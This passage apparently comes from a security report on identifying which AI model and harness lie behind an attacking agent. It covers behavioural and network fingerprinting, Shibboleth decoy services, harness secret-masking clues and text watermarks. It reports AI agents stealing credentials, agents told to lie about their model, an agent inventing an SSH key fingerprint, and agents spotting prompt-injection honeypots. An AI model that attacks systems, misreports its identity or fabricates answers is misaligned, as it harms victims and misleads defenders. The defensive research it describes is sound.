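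This is passive fingerprinting, in which the observer has no control over the model's instructions. The victim of an intrusion is in this position and has to work with whatever the intruder does. Identifying a model is easier for someone who can set its tasks. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes a way to check that a coding service runs the model it advertises. The tester gives the agent programming tasks designed for this purpose and watches how it checks its work, recovers from failures and handles a specification that conflicts with the tests. According to Pasquini and colleagues, that study covered 36 models.

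### From a recorded session to a guess

The observer first records sessions (a session is one agent's attempt at one task). On a website, a script in the page can log every click, scroll and keypress and when it happened. On a server, the log might contain the commands the agent typed.

Raw logs vary in length and are hard to compare, so the observer turns each one into a fixed-length list of numbers, called features. Suppose an agent clicks at 0, 4, 9 and 18 seconds. The gaps are 4, 5 and 9 seconds, so the mean gap is 6 seconds and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the gaps vary, is about 2.2 seconds. Other features might cover how often each type of action occurs, which commands the agent uses most, or how its software opens a network connection.

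The observer then trains a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on sessions whose model is known. The browsing studies below mostly use collections of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the mean gap is longer than five seconds, and training selects the questions that best separate the models. The observer then tests the classifier on sessions left out of training.

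A common measure of success is the F1 score. Suppose 75 of the test sessions came from one model. The classifier attributes 60 sessions to that model and is right about 45 of them. Its precision, the share of its attributions that are right, is 45/60, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of the model's sessions that it found, is 45/75, or 0.60. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

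A classifier needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for all the models, weighting each model equally.

### Fourteen models on Wikipedia and Amazon

*Known By Their Actions*, by Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, reports the most detailed passive experiment. They tested 14 models that can read screenshots, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and nine open-weight models that they ran themselves. In two sets of tasks, the models had to answer questions by browsing Wikipedia, and in two others they had to find a product on Amazon that matched a description. Each model attempted all 1,050 tasks once, for 14,700 sessions. The researchers used half the tasks for training and a quarter for the final test.

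Every model used the same harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model a screenshot and carries out the click, scroll or typing it chooses. A script in each page recorded these actions, and the researchers reduced each session to 41 features. They ignored network addresses and the browser's description of itself, which a visitor can fake.

The best type of classifier reached a macro F1 of 73% to 79% on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. The abstract's "up to 96% F1" is the score for a single model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. On one of the shopping sets, GLM-4.6V-Flash scored 45%.

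These scores depend on the number of candidate models. On one Wikipedia set, macro F1 was 0.97 with two candidates, 0.88 with six and 0.78 with all 14. Someone investigating a real intrusion would have many more candidates.

The classifier also needs a fairly long session. Averaged over the four sets, macro F1 was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, close to the 0.75 for complete sessions. The n8n servers that the DeepSeek agent checked on 7 May would have received only a few requests each, probably too few for the classifier to identify the model.

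Lugoloobi and colleagues found almost no correlation between how many questions a model answered correctly and how easily the classifier identified it. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% correctly and had an F1 of 0.69, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B answered 3% correctly and had an F1 of 0.90. Fourteen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the classifier clearly doesn't rely mainly on differences in competence.

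The researchers present their method as a threat to users, because a hostile website could identify a visiting agent's model and then choose a prompt injection known to work on it. A defender watching an intruder would collect and analyse the data in the same way.

### Why timing matters so much

The researchers measured how much each feature contributed to the classifier's decisions and found that timing contributed most. The most useful features included the variation in the gaps between actions, the average gap between clicks and the time before the first action.

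Timing can help identify a model because the harness has to wait for the model's reply before each action. A large model usually takes longer to reply than a small one, and a model that reasons at length takes longer than one that answers at once. These delays recur at every step, so even a session with ordinary-looking clicks provides many measurements of the model's speed.

The same delays also depend on the provider's hardware, how many other customers it is serving, the distance to its servers and any pause the harness adds, all of which can change while the model stays the same. A classifier trained while one provider's servers were overloaded might learn to recognise the slow service instead of the model.

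Lugoloobi and colleagues ran three open-weight models on two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. A classifier trained on one program's sessions and tested on the other's had a macro F1 of 0.83 to 0.84. Training on both raised this to between 0.94 and 0.97, so the serving program affects accuracy but doesn't prevent identification. The researchers did not vary chip type or server location.

When the researchers added random delays between actions, the classifier's scores fell sharply as the delays grew, but mostly recovered after retraining on delayed sessions. The retrained classifier relied more on what the agents did, such as where on the screen they clicked, how often they clicked links, and how much of their typing consisted of keys like Enter and Tab. In the test with two serving programs, features of this kind gave a macro F1 of 0.70 to 0.73 without any timing data, though with only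 three models to choose from.

So both the actions and the timing contain a fingerprint, but the recovery depended on labelled sessions with the same kind of delay. A defender facing an unfamiliar intruder doesn't have those, but could add various delays to their own training sessions and hope that one resembles the intruder's.

### A new task, website or harness

Most of the scores so far come from training and test sessions that were alike in everything but the particular question or product. Lugoloobi and colleagues also changed one condition at a time:

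| Difference between training and test sessions | Number of models | Macro F1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.07 |
| Different set of tasks on the same website | 14 | 0.41–0.56 | 0.07 |
| Different website | 14 | 0.26–0.30 | 0.07 |
| Different harness | 6 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.17 |
| None, with both harnesses in training | 6 | 0.74–0.81 | 0.17 |

F1 fell further in some individual cases than on average. The classifier identified Qwen3.5-27B with an F1 of 97% on one set of Wikipedia questions when it had trained on that set, but 2% when it had trained on the other. The two sets used the same website, harness and model, and differed only in the style of question.

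For the harness test, the researchers added Browser Use, which gives the model the page's text as well as a screenshot. Classifiers trained and tested on Browser Use worked about as well as those trained and tested on Midscene.js, but neither kind could identify models running in the other harness. The classifiers had learned how models behave in one particular harness, and the same model may behave quite differently in another because the harness determines what it sees and which actions it can take.

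Training on both harnesses restored the scores to 0.74–0.81. That helps a defender who knows which harnesses to expect, but it doesn't show that the classifier would work on a third harness, such as Hermes Agent or one of the many versions of ARTEX. With 14 models and ten harnesses, a defender would need sessions from all 140 combinations, recorded on systems like their own.

Changing the operator's instructions can also make a model harder to identify. In a test with four models, the researchers replaced the original shopping prompt with one that prescribed a fixed procedure, such as starting with a single search and checking results in order. Macro F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44. It rose to 0.96 once the classifier had trained on sessions with the new prompt, but the victim of an intrusion normally doesn't know the intruder's prompt.

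### Commands typed on a honeypot

None of those agents was attacking anything. *Trace* (Ediga and Chattopadhyay, 2026) is the passive study closest to a real intrusion. It identified the model family behind a penetration-testing agent from the shell commands the agent ran on a honeypot. Pasquini and colleagues report that it identified the right family in 98% of sessions, with seven models to choose from.

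That is higher than the scores for clicks with a similar number of candidates, possibly because commands contain more information. A click has a position and a time, whereas someone looking for passwords on a server can choose among many tools, options and search terms, and combine them in different orders. But the two experiments differ in too many ways for their scores to be a fair comparison of clicks with commands.

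The 98% also comes from favourable conditions. Each family had only one model, so the experiment can't show whether the classifier recognised a habit shared by, for example, all DeepSeek models or one peculiar to a single release. Defenders would want to know this because companies replace their models every few months. All the agents did the same task in one scenario, which was similar to a hacking-contest exercise. The training and test sessions came from the same pool, as in the first row of the table above. Ediga and Chattopadhyay did not try to identify the harness.

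*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) makes it more plausible that such habits exist outside that one scenario. It compared ten coding agents and found that the way they solved problems was enough to identify them. It also found that similar models behaved more alike, as did models related by distillation, which means training one model on another's output. An attacker's model could therefore be mistaken for the one it learned from.

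### Handshakes, headers and mouse movements

Clicks and commands show what an agent does once it is connected, and the connection itself also carries information. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it begins a TLS handshake by sending a list of the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference. JA4 is a standard way of condensing this message into a short code. The program then sends HTTP headers, short lines that describe the browser and the request.

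Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, combined these traces with timing and behaviour. They built a website with seven test pages and sent six agents through it 30 times each. Three were the open-source harnesses AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, all running GPT-5.4-mini. The others were computer-use agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each running its own company's model. For comparison, the researchers recorded 30 people and three conventional web crawlers, which fetch pages by following links.

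| Evidence | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | Average gap between requests | 86% |
| TLS and connection settings | Preferred order of encryption methods | 77% |
| HTTP headers | Whether the browser states a language | 82% |
| Behaviour on the page | Mouse movements and keystrokes | 100% |

The 100% covers agents and people but not crawlers, which don't run the script that records behaviour. The other three figures include crawlers, which were very easy to recognise. Without crawlers, the average F1 would be about 0.79 for timing, 0.64 for TLS and 0.70 for headers, so behaviour's lead is larger than the table shows.

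The network traces of the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agents were almost identical. The classifier never correctly identified the Google agent from TLS or headers alone. Browser Use was much easier to identify, because 89% of its requests contained combinations of headers that a real browser would not send. These combinations come from the harness, and its developers could remove them in an update.

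Some of the network evidence may identify the computer instead of the agent. The Chromium browser ranks encryption methods differently depending on whether the machine has special hardware for one of them, and Kang and colleagues think this explains why their agents fell into two groups. The same agent might switch groups on another rented server. The people in the study all used the same laptop, so the high F1 of 0.97 for recognising humans from TLS may partly come from recognising that laptop. Removing the features most closely tied to the machine and browser lowered the TLS score only from 0.74 to 0.71, but the researchers did not test the agents on new machines.

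The perfect score for behaviour also might not carry over to an ordinary website, because the researchers designed the pages to bring out differences. For example, one button appeared only when the pointer passed over a panel, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. The other four agents skipped the last page in every run, and the classifier's features included which pages each visitor opened. With the same site, the same prompt and 30 similar runs per agent, such differences are enough to tell all the visitors apart.

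The experiment does show how much the harness contributes. The classifier told AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern apart without error, even though all three were running the same model. Lugoloobi and colleagues had kept the harness the same and told the models apart. Both the model and the harness affect an intruder's traces, and a defender who knows neither has to separate their effects.

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle and colleagues recorded network and browser fingerprints on decoy websites. The tools they tested included Selenium, Puppeteer and Playwright, which let a script control a browser, as well as Browser Use and Crawl4AI, a crawler built for AI applications. They also tested "stealth" versions of Browser Use and Crawl4AI. Ordinary automation tools are an important comparison because agents often use them internally. If an agent controls its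 browser through Playwright, its handshake may look much like that of a simple Playwright script, in which case the handshake won't show whether a language model is involved.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded 1,000 sessions from each of seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, and 546 sessions by students. Browser fingerprints were of limited use when several agents shared the same browser, and behaviour worked better. Some agents pasted text where others typed it, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the pointer across the screen. The study's classifier detected all seven agents, while the bot detection sold by Cloudflare, a large internet security company, detected one.

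### From browsing to break-ins

Many intruders would never produce the data that these browsing studies rely on. A script in a web page can record clicks only if the visitor opens the page in a browser that runs the script. An agent that logs in over SSH, or sends requests to a website from a command-line tool, produces no clicks or mouse movements. The victim would still have the timing of requests, the handshakes and perhaps the commands. Of the studies described here, only *Trace* tested whether commands could identify the model behind an attack.

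Lugoloobi and colleagues also assume the site already knows the visitor is an agent, and their classifier has no category for people or scripts. On an ordinary network, it would assign every customer and password-guessing script to one of the 14 models. A defender would have to filter out that traffic first, which brings back the base-rate problem, or use the classifier only on intrusions that other evidence attributes to an agent.

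Base rates matter again when choosing between models, because each of the 14 contributed the same number of test sessions. A classifier with a precision and recall of 0.75 for one model in this test wrongly attributes about 2% of the other models' sessions to it. If only 100 of 10,000 real intrusions used that model, the classifier would correctly identify 75 of them and wrongly attribute about 190 others to it. Fewer than three in ten attributions to that model would be correct.

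Website fingerprinting, an older field that tries to identify the sites a person visits from patterns in encrypted traffic, has already seen good laboratory results fail in more realistic conditions. *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs* tested nine methods on traffic from 20 modern websites. All nine scored under 10% accuracy when trained only on scripted browsing, which lacks the variety of real users' behaviour. Studies of AI agents could have a similar weakness if they train on only one prompt and one harness.

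#### When the right answer is not on the list

A closed-set classifier has a further problem that more training sessions of the same models can't fix. Suppose a defender has trained one on models A, B and C, and the intruder is using model D. The classifier estimates how likely each candidate would be to produce the session it has been given. It then divides each estimate by their total, so that the reported probabilities add up to 100%. With invented numbers:

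| Candidate | Likelihood of such a session | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | 1% |
| B | 0.0097 | 97% |
| C | 0.0002 | 2% |

The classifier names B with 97% confidence. But if genuine sessions by B usually have a likelihood of around 0.3, this one is a very poor match, and B scores 97% only because A and C match even worse. The division removes the information that would have shown the defender how poor the match is. Because D is not among the candidates, the classifier cannot give the right answer.

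One remedy is to reject any session whose best match has a likelihood below a set minimum, and 0.05 would work here. This remedy would fail if D behaved so much like B that its sessions scored 0.2, because a minimum high enough to exclude them would also exclude many of B's sessions.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested how well their classifier could tell that a session came from an unknown model by leaving each of the 14 models out of training in turn. They used AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen session by an unknown model as less familiar than one by a known model. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Most models scored above 0.60, but a score just above that still means the classifier gets the order wrong in almost four out of ten pairs. The best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one set of Wikipedia questions. Seed-2.0-Lite scored only 0.38 on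 one of the shopping sets, so the classifier usually rated its sessions as more familiar than those of models it had been trained on.

A defender who recognises that a model is unfamiliar can try to add it to the classifier. Retraining the classifier on all 14 models took about three seconds, but collecting the sessions took about three days and cost $2,890 in fees to model providers. The defender also has to be able to run the new model, which rules out unreleased ones like the research model in the Hugging Face attack.

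## Shibboleth: decoy services that draw out an attacker's model and software

The classifiers in the browsing studies had to work with whatever an agent did on a website, but the owner of a decoy can decide what a visitor must do to get anything out of it. In November 2026, Pasquini and colleagues presented Shibboleth, a set of decoy services holding credentials that an attacking agent is likely to look for. Most of the services release the credentials only after the agent has named its model or written some ordinary office paperwork, both of which help to identify the model. Another decoy identifies the harness from how it handles passwords and slow requests.

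The system is named after a story in the Book of Judges, in which guards at a river crossing made fugitives say "shibboleth" and recognised their enemies by the accent. Earlier honeypots, such as Palisade's, planted instructions addressed to the model. Shibboleth relies instead on the agent's own task, since the agent has to fill in the form to get the credentials.

### Four decoys

| Decoy | What it offers | What the agent must supply | What it can identify |
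|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | Keys and passwords for electrical substations | The model's name; a log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback note | Model |
| A2A change desk | Deployment keys or control commands | The names of the model and harness; a four-part plan for a change | Model and harness |
| SSH machine | Keys, credentials and operating manuals | The names of the model and harness | Model and harness |
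| Fleet controller | Software packages for a group of machines | Nothing about itself | Harness |

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. A2A is a similar standard for messages between agents. An optional MCP feature called sampling lets a server request text from the connecting program's model. The decoy makes sampling compulsory and adds a field for the model's name, so the request looks like a technical requirement of the service.

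In one run, Mistral Medium 3.5, running in the OpenClaw harness, sent the decoy an empty opening request. The decoy returned an error listing the missing fields. Two seconds later the agent tried again, correctly naming its model and calling itself "openclaw-agent".

The agent then has to justify its request for the keys, as an engineer might at a company with strict change controls. For example, it must write a log entry of at least 80 characters for the maintenance window in which it will use them. The decoy rejects text that the agent has already submitted.

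### How well a request separates two agents

Some requests reveal more than others. Almost any intruder might try the username "admin", but two models are unlikely to write the same log entry. Pasquini and colleagues measure the difference with total variation distance, which compares how often two agents give each possible answer. If *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities that the two agents give answer *x*, then

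distance = ½ × the sum over all answers of |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

The distance is 0 if the agents answer in exactly the same way and 1 if their answers never overlap. Here are two invented agents and two requests:

| Request | Answer | Agent A | Agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Username | "admin" | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Username | "root" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Log entry | Begins "Change window" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
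| Log entry | Begins "Operator log" | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Log entry | Begins some other way | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The username has a distance of ½ × 0.20 = 0.10, and the opening of the log entry has a distance of ½ × 1.40 = 0.70. If the two agents are equally common and a defender who sees one answer picks the agent more likely to give it, the defender will be right 55% of the time using the username and 85% of the time using the opening of the log entry.

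With more than two agents, the researchers define a request's discriminative power as the expected distance over pairs of different agents. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, before counting harnesses, and the average can be high even when one pair hardly differs. On the SSH decoy, for instance, GLM-5.3-Flash tended to give its name as GLM-5.3, another model in the test.

Nobody can calculate this measure exactly for free text, because there are too many possible texts. The researchers estimated it by experiment while developing the decoys. Claude Opus 5 designed a decoy, five models attacked it three times each, and another AI agent tried to sort the recordings by attacker without seeing the labels. The attacking agents were then asked whether they had suspected a trap. A separate agent used all this to revise the decoy for the next round.

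The researchers tuned the decoys partly on the five models that were hardest to identify of the 15 in the final test. Results could therefore be worse for models released since.

### From a declared name to a model

Agents often declare several names. In the main experiment, 80% of runs contained more than one declaration and 32% contained at least one false name. Many false names were placeholders, such as "x", and others were names of retired models. Thirteen of the 15 models called themselves Claude 3.5 Sonnet at some point, and 12 called themselves GPT-4o. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that these names are common in training data, or that some models learned them from other models' output.

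Shibboleth found that a simple rule was enough to identify the model. The rule takes the first declaration that is neither malformed nor on a list of common false names. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the names of six older models, all of which the decoy refused, before giving its own, which the rule picks. Over all runs, the rule found the right model 89% of the time, compared with 76% for always taking the first declaration.

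The rule needs no earlier recordings of a model, so it can identify a model the defender has never seen. But it needs an up-to-date list of false names, and it would miss an attacker who really was using a model on that list.

### From a piece of writing to a model

If no declaration passes the rule, the system analyzes the agent's writing instead. It breaks each text into runs of two to five characters within words, so "window" contributes "wi", "win", "wind" and so on. It counts these runs and gives more weight to those that appear in fewer texts. This turns each text into a long list of numbers, and the system averages the lists from one attack to get that attack's fingerprint.

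For each known model, the defender stores a template, which is the average fingerprint of a few recorded attacks. The system subtracts the overall average from every fingerprint and template, so that only the differences between models remain. It then finds the template with the highest cosine similarity to the new attack's fingerprint. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

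Suppose only two character runs matter. The attack scores 0.3 and −0.1 on them, model A's template scores 0.6 and −0.3, and model B's scores −0.2 and 0.4. The attack's similarity is 0.99 to A and −0.71 to B, so the system names A.

The system always picks the nearest template, however poor the match, so it can't detect that the right model is missing. That makes it a closed-set method by the usual definition, although Pasquini and colleagues call it open-set because adding a model takes only a few recordings and no retraining. Only the declared name can reveal a model that has no template.

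### Recognising the harness

The harness affects what an agent writes much less than the model does, so to identify the harness, the researchers looked for behaviour that comes from its own code.

The fleet controller imitates a system for updating software on many machines, and its last update has failed. Its log contains three credentials. Some harnesses mask secrets, which means that they replace part of anything resembling a password before the model reads it. They differ in what they mask:

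| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Whole | Masked | Whole | Whole |
| Two-part token | Masked | Whole | Whole | Whole |
| Three-part token | Masked | Masked | Whole | Whole |

Every harness leaves at least one credential intact, so the agent can always log in and continue. An intruder who logs in with the complete three-part token can't be using Hermes Agent or OpenClaw with their usual masking. If the intruder tries a shortened token, defenders learn even more, because the two harnesses shorten tokens differently.

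The decoy also measures a harness's time limits by taking 150 seconds to answer a request that looks as though it should be instant. Some harnesses stop a slow command, which closes the connection. Others leave it running and let the model do something else, so new requests arrive while the old one is still open. According to OpenClaw's *Background exec and process tool*, by default that harness returns control to the model after ten seconds and stops the command after 1,800. With those settings, the slow request would stay open for the full 150 seconds, and the decoy could receive others after about ten seconds.

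The third clue is whether the harness runs several tool calls at once. The agent has to check each failed machine before retrying the update, and models often request all the checks in a single step. The decoy waits a second or two before answering each check, so the checks overlap if the harness runs them in parallel. Otherwise, each check arrives only after the decoy has answered the previous one.

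Each observation rules out some harnesses, and the defender keeps those consistent with all of them. For example, if an intruder uses the complete two-part token, that rules out Hermes Agent, and if it then sends new requests ten seconds into the long wait, that fits OpenClaw. However, a model in any harness can produce the same behavior by choosing to run a slow command in the background. When the model could have produced the evidence itself, the researchers treat it as a "lean" rather than a strict reading.

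These clues depend on settings that operators can change for ordinary reasons. OpenClaw's two limits are adjustable, and Anthropic's *Environment variables* shows how to set Claude Code's default command limit, using five minutes as an example. Updates to a harness can also change its behaviour, so a defender would have to keep updating the rules.

### Results with 15 models

In the main experiment, 15 models attacked the MCP, A2A and SSH decoys. The harnesses were Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, OpenCode and, for Claude Opus 5 only, Claude Code. Each pairing of model and harness attacked a decoy six times. For each attack, the researchers randomly chose one of seven tasks, such as collecting credentials, copying sensitive data or keeping access after a password change. Each task had five wordings.

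Shibboleth tested the writing classifier in three ways. The easiest test used only models, harnesses and tasks from the recordings that the templates were built from. The second held out a whole task, and the third held out a whole harness.

| Decoy | Evidence | Familiar conditions | New task | New harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Declared name | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| MCP | Writing | 45% | 36% | 41% |
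| MCP | Both | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| A2A | Declared name | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A2A | Writing | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| A2A | Both | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| SSH | Declared name | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. Most of the accuracy comes from the declared name, and adding the writing raises it by only two or three percentage points. Guesses based on the writing alone are well above chance, but they are wrong about half the time or more. The writing is more useful for narrowing the list of candidates, since the right model was among the top three guesses in 54% to 78% of runs.

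The writing classifier's score dropped by at most four points when the harness changed, while the classifiers trained on clicks and timing did little better than guessing. The experiments used different models, tasks and measures, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model's prose changes less between harnesses than its browsing does.

Accuracy also varied between models. With both kinds of evidence, the system identified Grok 4.6 every time and Hy3 79% of the time. From writing alone, it identified Grok 4.6 in 81% of runs and GLM-5.3 in 21%. So how much a defender should trust an identification depends partly on which model the system names.

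The researchers tested the fleet controller separately, with six models and four harnesses, and wrote its rules before the attacks took place. It identified the correct harness in 92% of runs, ranging from 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw to 96% for Claude Code. The strict readings singled out a harness in only 44% of runs, but they were always correct when they did. The other correct answers came from leans. Of the six failures, three came from short sessions that left too little evidence, and three came from leans toward the wrong harness.

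The score for Claude Code is hard to interpret because Claude Opus 5 was the only model run with it and was never run with other software. Most of the correct answers for Claude Code came from leans, which partly depend on the model's choices, so the rules may have matched some habits of Claude Opus 5.

Agents also declared their harness. Those declarations were right in 85% of runs on the A2A decoy and 81% on the SSH decoy.

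### Agents with a false name

An operator who knows about Shibboleth can tell an agent to lie about which model it is. To test this, Pasquini and colleagues used system prompts to tell six models never to reveal their identity, and to give the name of another real model if asked. They used three false names, none of which belonged to the 15 models in the main experiment.

The agents gave the false name in 92% of these runs. Declared names identified the right model 8% of the time, down from 95% without the instruction. The combined method also fell to 8%, because it accepts any valid name before analyzing the writing.

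The writing still identified 77% of the agents that lied, compared with 81% when the same six models had no instruction to lie. This test was easier than the main experiment, where the writing identified 36% to 54%. It used only the A2A decoy, where the writing had already worked better. Each model had one harness and one task, getting initial access, and the templates already included recordings of all of them. The 36% came from the MCP decoy with a task missing from the templates.

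The choice of models probably explains little of the gap. In the main experiment, the writing identified these six in about 53% of runs on average, compared with 49% for all 15. The single familiar task probably mattered more, especially if it led agents to write more than some of the other tasks did.

The useful comparison, 81% against 77%, therefore suggests that hiding a model's name does little to disguise its prose. If the main A2A results fell by the same four points, the writing would still identify about half the agents. The instruction didn't cover style, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an operator also asked the agent to write differently.

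The researchers propose believing a declared name only if the defender has a template for that model, and otherwise relying on the agent's writing. This raised accuracy against lying agents from 8% to 79%, partly because all three false names were outside the 15 models with templates. An agent that claimed to be one of those 15 would still fool the defender. The change also gives up the main advantage of asking for a name, which was that it could identify a model the defender had never seen.

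### A required field compared with prompt injection

A defender could instead use prompt injection to ask for the model's name. Pasquini and colleagues compared the two approaches by having five models attack different versions of the MCP decoy, three times each. One version had the required field. Two others each had a published injection, written as if by the agent's user, that told the agent to send its model's name to a particular address. One of these injections addressed the agent as Mixtral, an older model.

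The required field obtained the true name in 14 of 15 runs. The injections obtained it in none of 30.

In response to the injections, the agents sent 27 messages to the address, but these were empty, contained placeholders such as "test-model" or repeated the name Mixtral. A defender could still have inferred from them that a language model was present, but not which one.

The injection also exposed the decoy. Every agent in those two versions recognised the text as a prompt injection during the attack. The researchers excluded 20 runs across the experiment from their count of suspicions because the agent had found the word "trap" in the name of a laboratory machine. In 12 of the 21 remaining runs with an injection, the agent called its target a honeypot or trap. The agents kept attacking but told their operator, and one recommended warning other agents about the address. No agent treated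 the required field as hostile during the attack, although two of nine mentioned it afterwards when the interviewer asked what had seemed suspicious.

This was a small experiment with one well-known injection, and a defender might do better with new wording. The boundary between the two methods is also unclear, as the researchers acknowledge. An error message that tells an agent to supply its model's name is still text that someone wrote to influence a language model. It seems to work because the request fits the service and the agent must comply to continue.

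Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes a commercial product that uses a similar idea. The product is a decoy web service that offers to help visiting agents and then questions them about their plans and the machine they are running on. Thinkst reports that agents set off the alarm every time in its own tests, but it gives no figure for how often their answers were true. When the service asked one agent for the fingerprint of its SSH key, which could help identify the attacker's machine, the agent made one up. Defenders should therefore check such answers against other evidence before acting on them.

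### Outside the laboratory

Pasquini and colleagues have put some of their decoys on the internet and recorded real attacks. In one attack, the system identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which was in their experiments. This supports the claim that declarations can reveal unfamiliar software. However, they describe such findings as sparse, and they don't report the number of attacks or any confirmation from the attacker's side.

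The laboratory results also leave out much of what a defender would face. The experiment included few proprietary models, because the most capable ones often refused to carry out attacks. Claude Opus 5 was included because the researchers belonged to a programme that gives security specialists wider access. Attackers also get around refusals, as GTG-1002 did, so a defender might meet the missing models.

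All the visitors in the experiments were AI agents. Few ordinary scripts would get past a form that requires original writing, but a person might fill it in by hand, and the classifier would still attribute the visit to a model. The researchers also sent every agent straight to a decoy, but an intruder on a real network may never find one.

In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released a new version of the standard without the opening handshake in which the MCP decoy asks for a name. The new version also discourages sampling, though it will keep working for at least twelve months. Agents in the researchers' published examples still used a version from 2024, so the decoy was not yet obsolete. In the new version, each request identifies the program that sent it, which might give defenders another place to ask for the model.

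Attackers can also study the decoys, because their code is public. The researchers expect any single deception to lose its effect as it becomes known, so they automated the design of new ones.

### From the model to the provider

Even correctly identifying the model may not tell the victim which company to contact, since an open-weight model may have several providers or none. Nous Research's *Provider Routing*, part of the documentation for Hermes Agent, gives an example in which the agent gets Kimi K2.6 from either Moonshot, the model's developer, or Together AI.

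Proprietary models have fewer legitimate sellers, but often more than one. Anthropic's documentation describes how to connect Claude Code to cloud services from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or to any other gateway. A defender who correctly identified Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code would know that Anthropic made both, but the attacker's account might be with Amazon.

Routing services add another company to the chain. OpenRouter gives customers a single account for more than 400 models from over 60 providers. By default, it chooses which provider runs the model a customer selects. If that provider fails or limits the customer's requests, OpenRouter sends them to another that offers the same model. The calls from one intrusion could therefore end up in several providers' logs, while the customer's account is with OpenRouter.

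Some resellers are much harder to trace. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", which sell unofficial access to models, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. Customers use the seller's credentials, so a developer that found the right calls in its logs would probably find the seller's account, where many customers' requests are mixed together. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results, and investigators might struggle to recover any records those services kept.

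These services may not supply the model they advertise. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three of the services, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. So an attacker's agent could report the model its operator paid for while a different model chose its actions. If the agent's writing pointed to a different model from the one it reported, the defender could not assume that the operator had told the agent to misreport its model.

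Declarations occasionally also contain a clue to the provider. In one published Shibboleth example, the agent gave its model as "openrouter/moonshotai/kimi-k3", which is probably how the name appeared in its harness's settings. Pasquini and colleagues treated names with and without the "openrouter/" prefix as the same and did not test whether the prefix was accurate. If it was, the victim would know to contact OpenRouter, which would have to find the account among all those using that model at the time.

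## Watermarks and agent identifiers: marks put on agents deliberately

Shibboleth and the browsing classifiers look for unintended habits in a model's behaviour. Developers could make identification easier by marking their models' work deliberately. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer puts into a model's output and can later detect with a key. It could help trace an attack if the attacker's model adds one and enough of the output reaches the victim. An agent identifier is a credential that an agent presents openly, with details such as who is responsible for the agent. Identifiers mostly help defenders recognise agents that are not attacking them.

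### How a text watermark works

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and choose each one from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 or more. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes biasing these choices. Before each token, the software combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a random-looking number, which it uses to split the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens. It then raises the scores of the favoured tokens before the model picks one. Because the split depends on the previous token, no single word is favoured throughout.

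In one tested setting, the boost multiplies the odds of a favoured token by about 7.4. If two words were equally likely before the boost and only one is favoured, the model picks that one 88% of the time. An unfavoured word that had a 99% chance, as "Obama" might after "Barack", still has a 93% chance. The watermark therefore shows up mainly where several words are plausible.

Anyone with the key can repeat the split for each token of a suspicious text and count the favoured ones, without needing access to the model. If *G* is the number of favoured tokens, *T* the total, and γ the share of favoured tokens expected in unmarked text, then

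z = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The top line is the surplus of favoured tokens, and the bottom line is the amount by which the count normally varies in unmarked text. Here are two cases with γ = 0.5:

| Text | Tokens | Favoured | Expected if unmarked | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few paragraphs | 200 | 130 | 100 | 4.2 |
| A short shell command | 25 | 16 | 12.5 | 1.4 |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which unmarked text passes about three times in 100,000. The paragraphs pass, but the command can't be identified as watermarked, because about one in nine unmarked commands of that length would have at least 16 favoured tokens by chance. The share of favoured tokens is almost the same in both, 65% in the paragraphs and 64% in the command, so the results differ because of length. At 65%, a text needs about 178 tokens to reach the threshold.

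A defender could pool several commands from one intruder. Nine commands like the one in the table would have 144 favoured tokens out of 225, for a z of 4.2. The commands would have to be different, because a repeated phrase gets the same score each time, and the researchers recommend counting it only once.

Even a threshold of 4 is too low for mass traffic. It would produce about 240 false alarms across the eight million attempts on Palisade's honeypot, which included eight potential agents.

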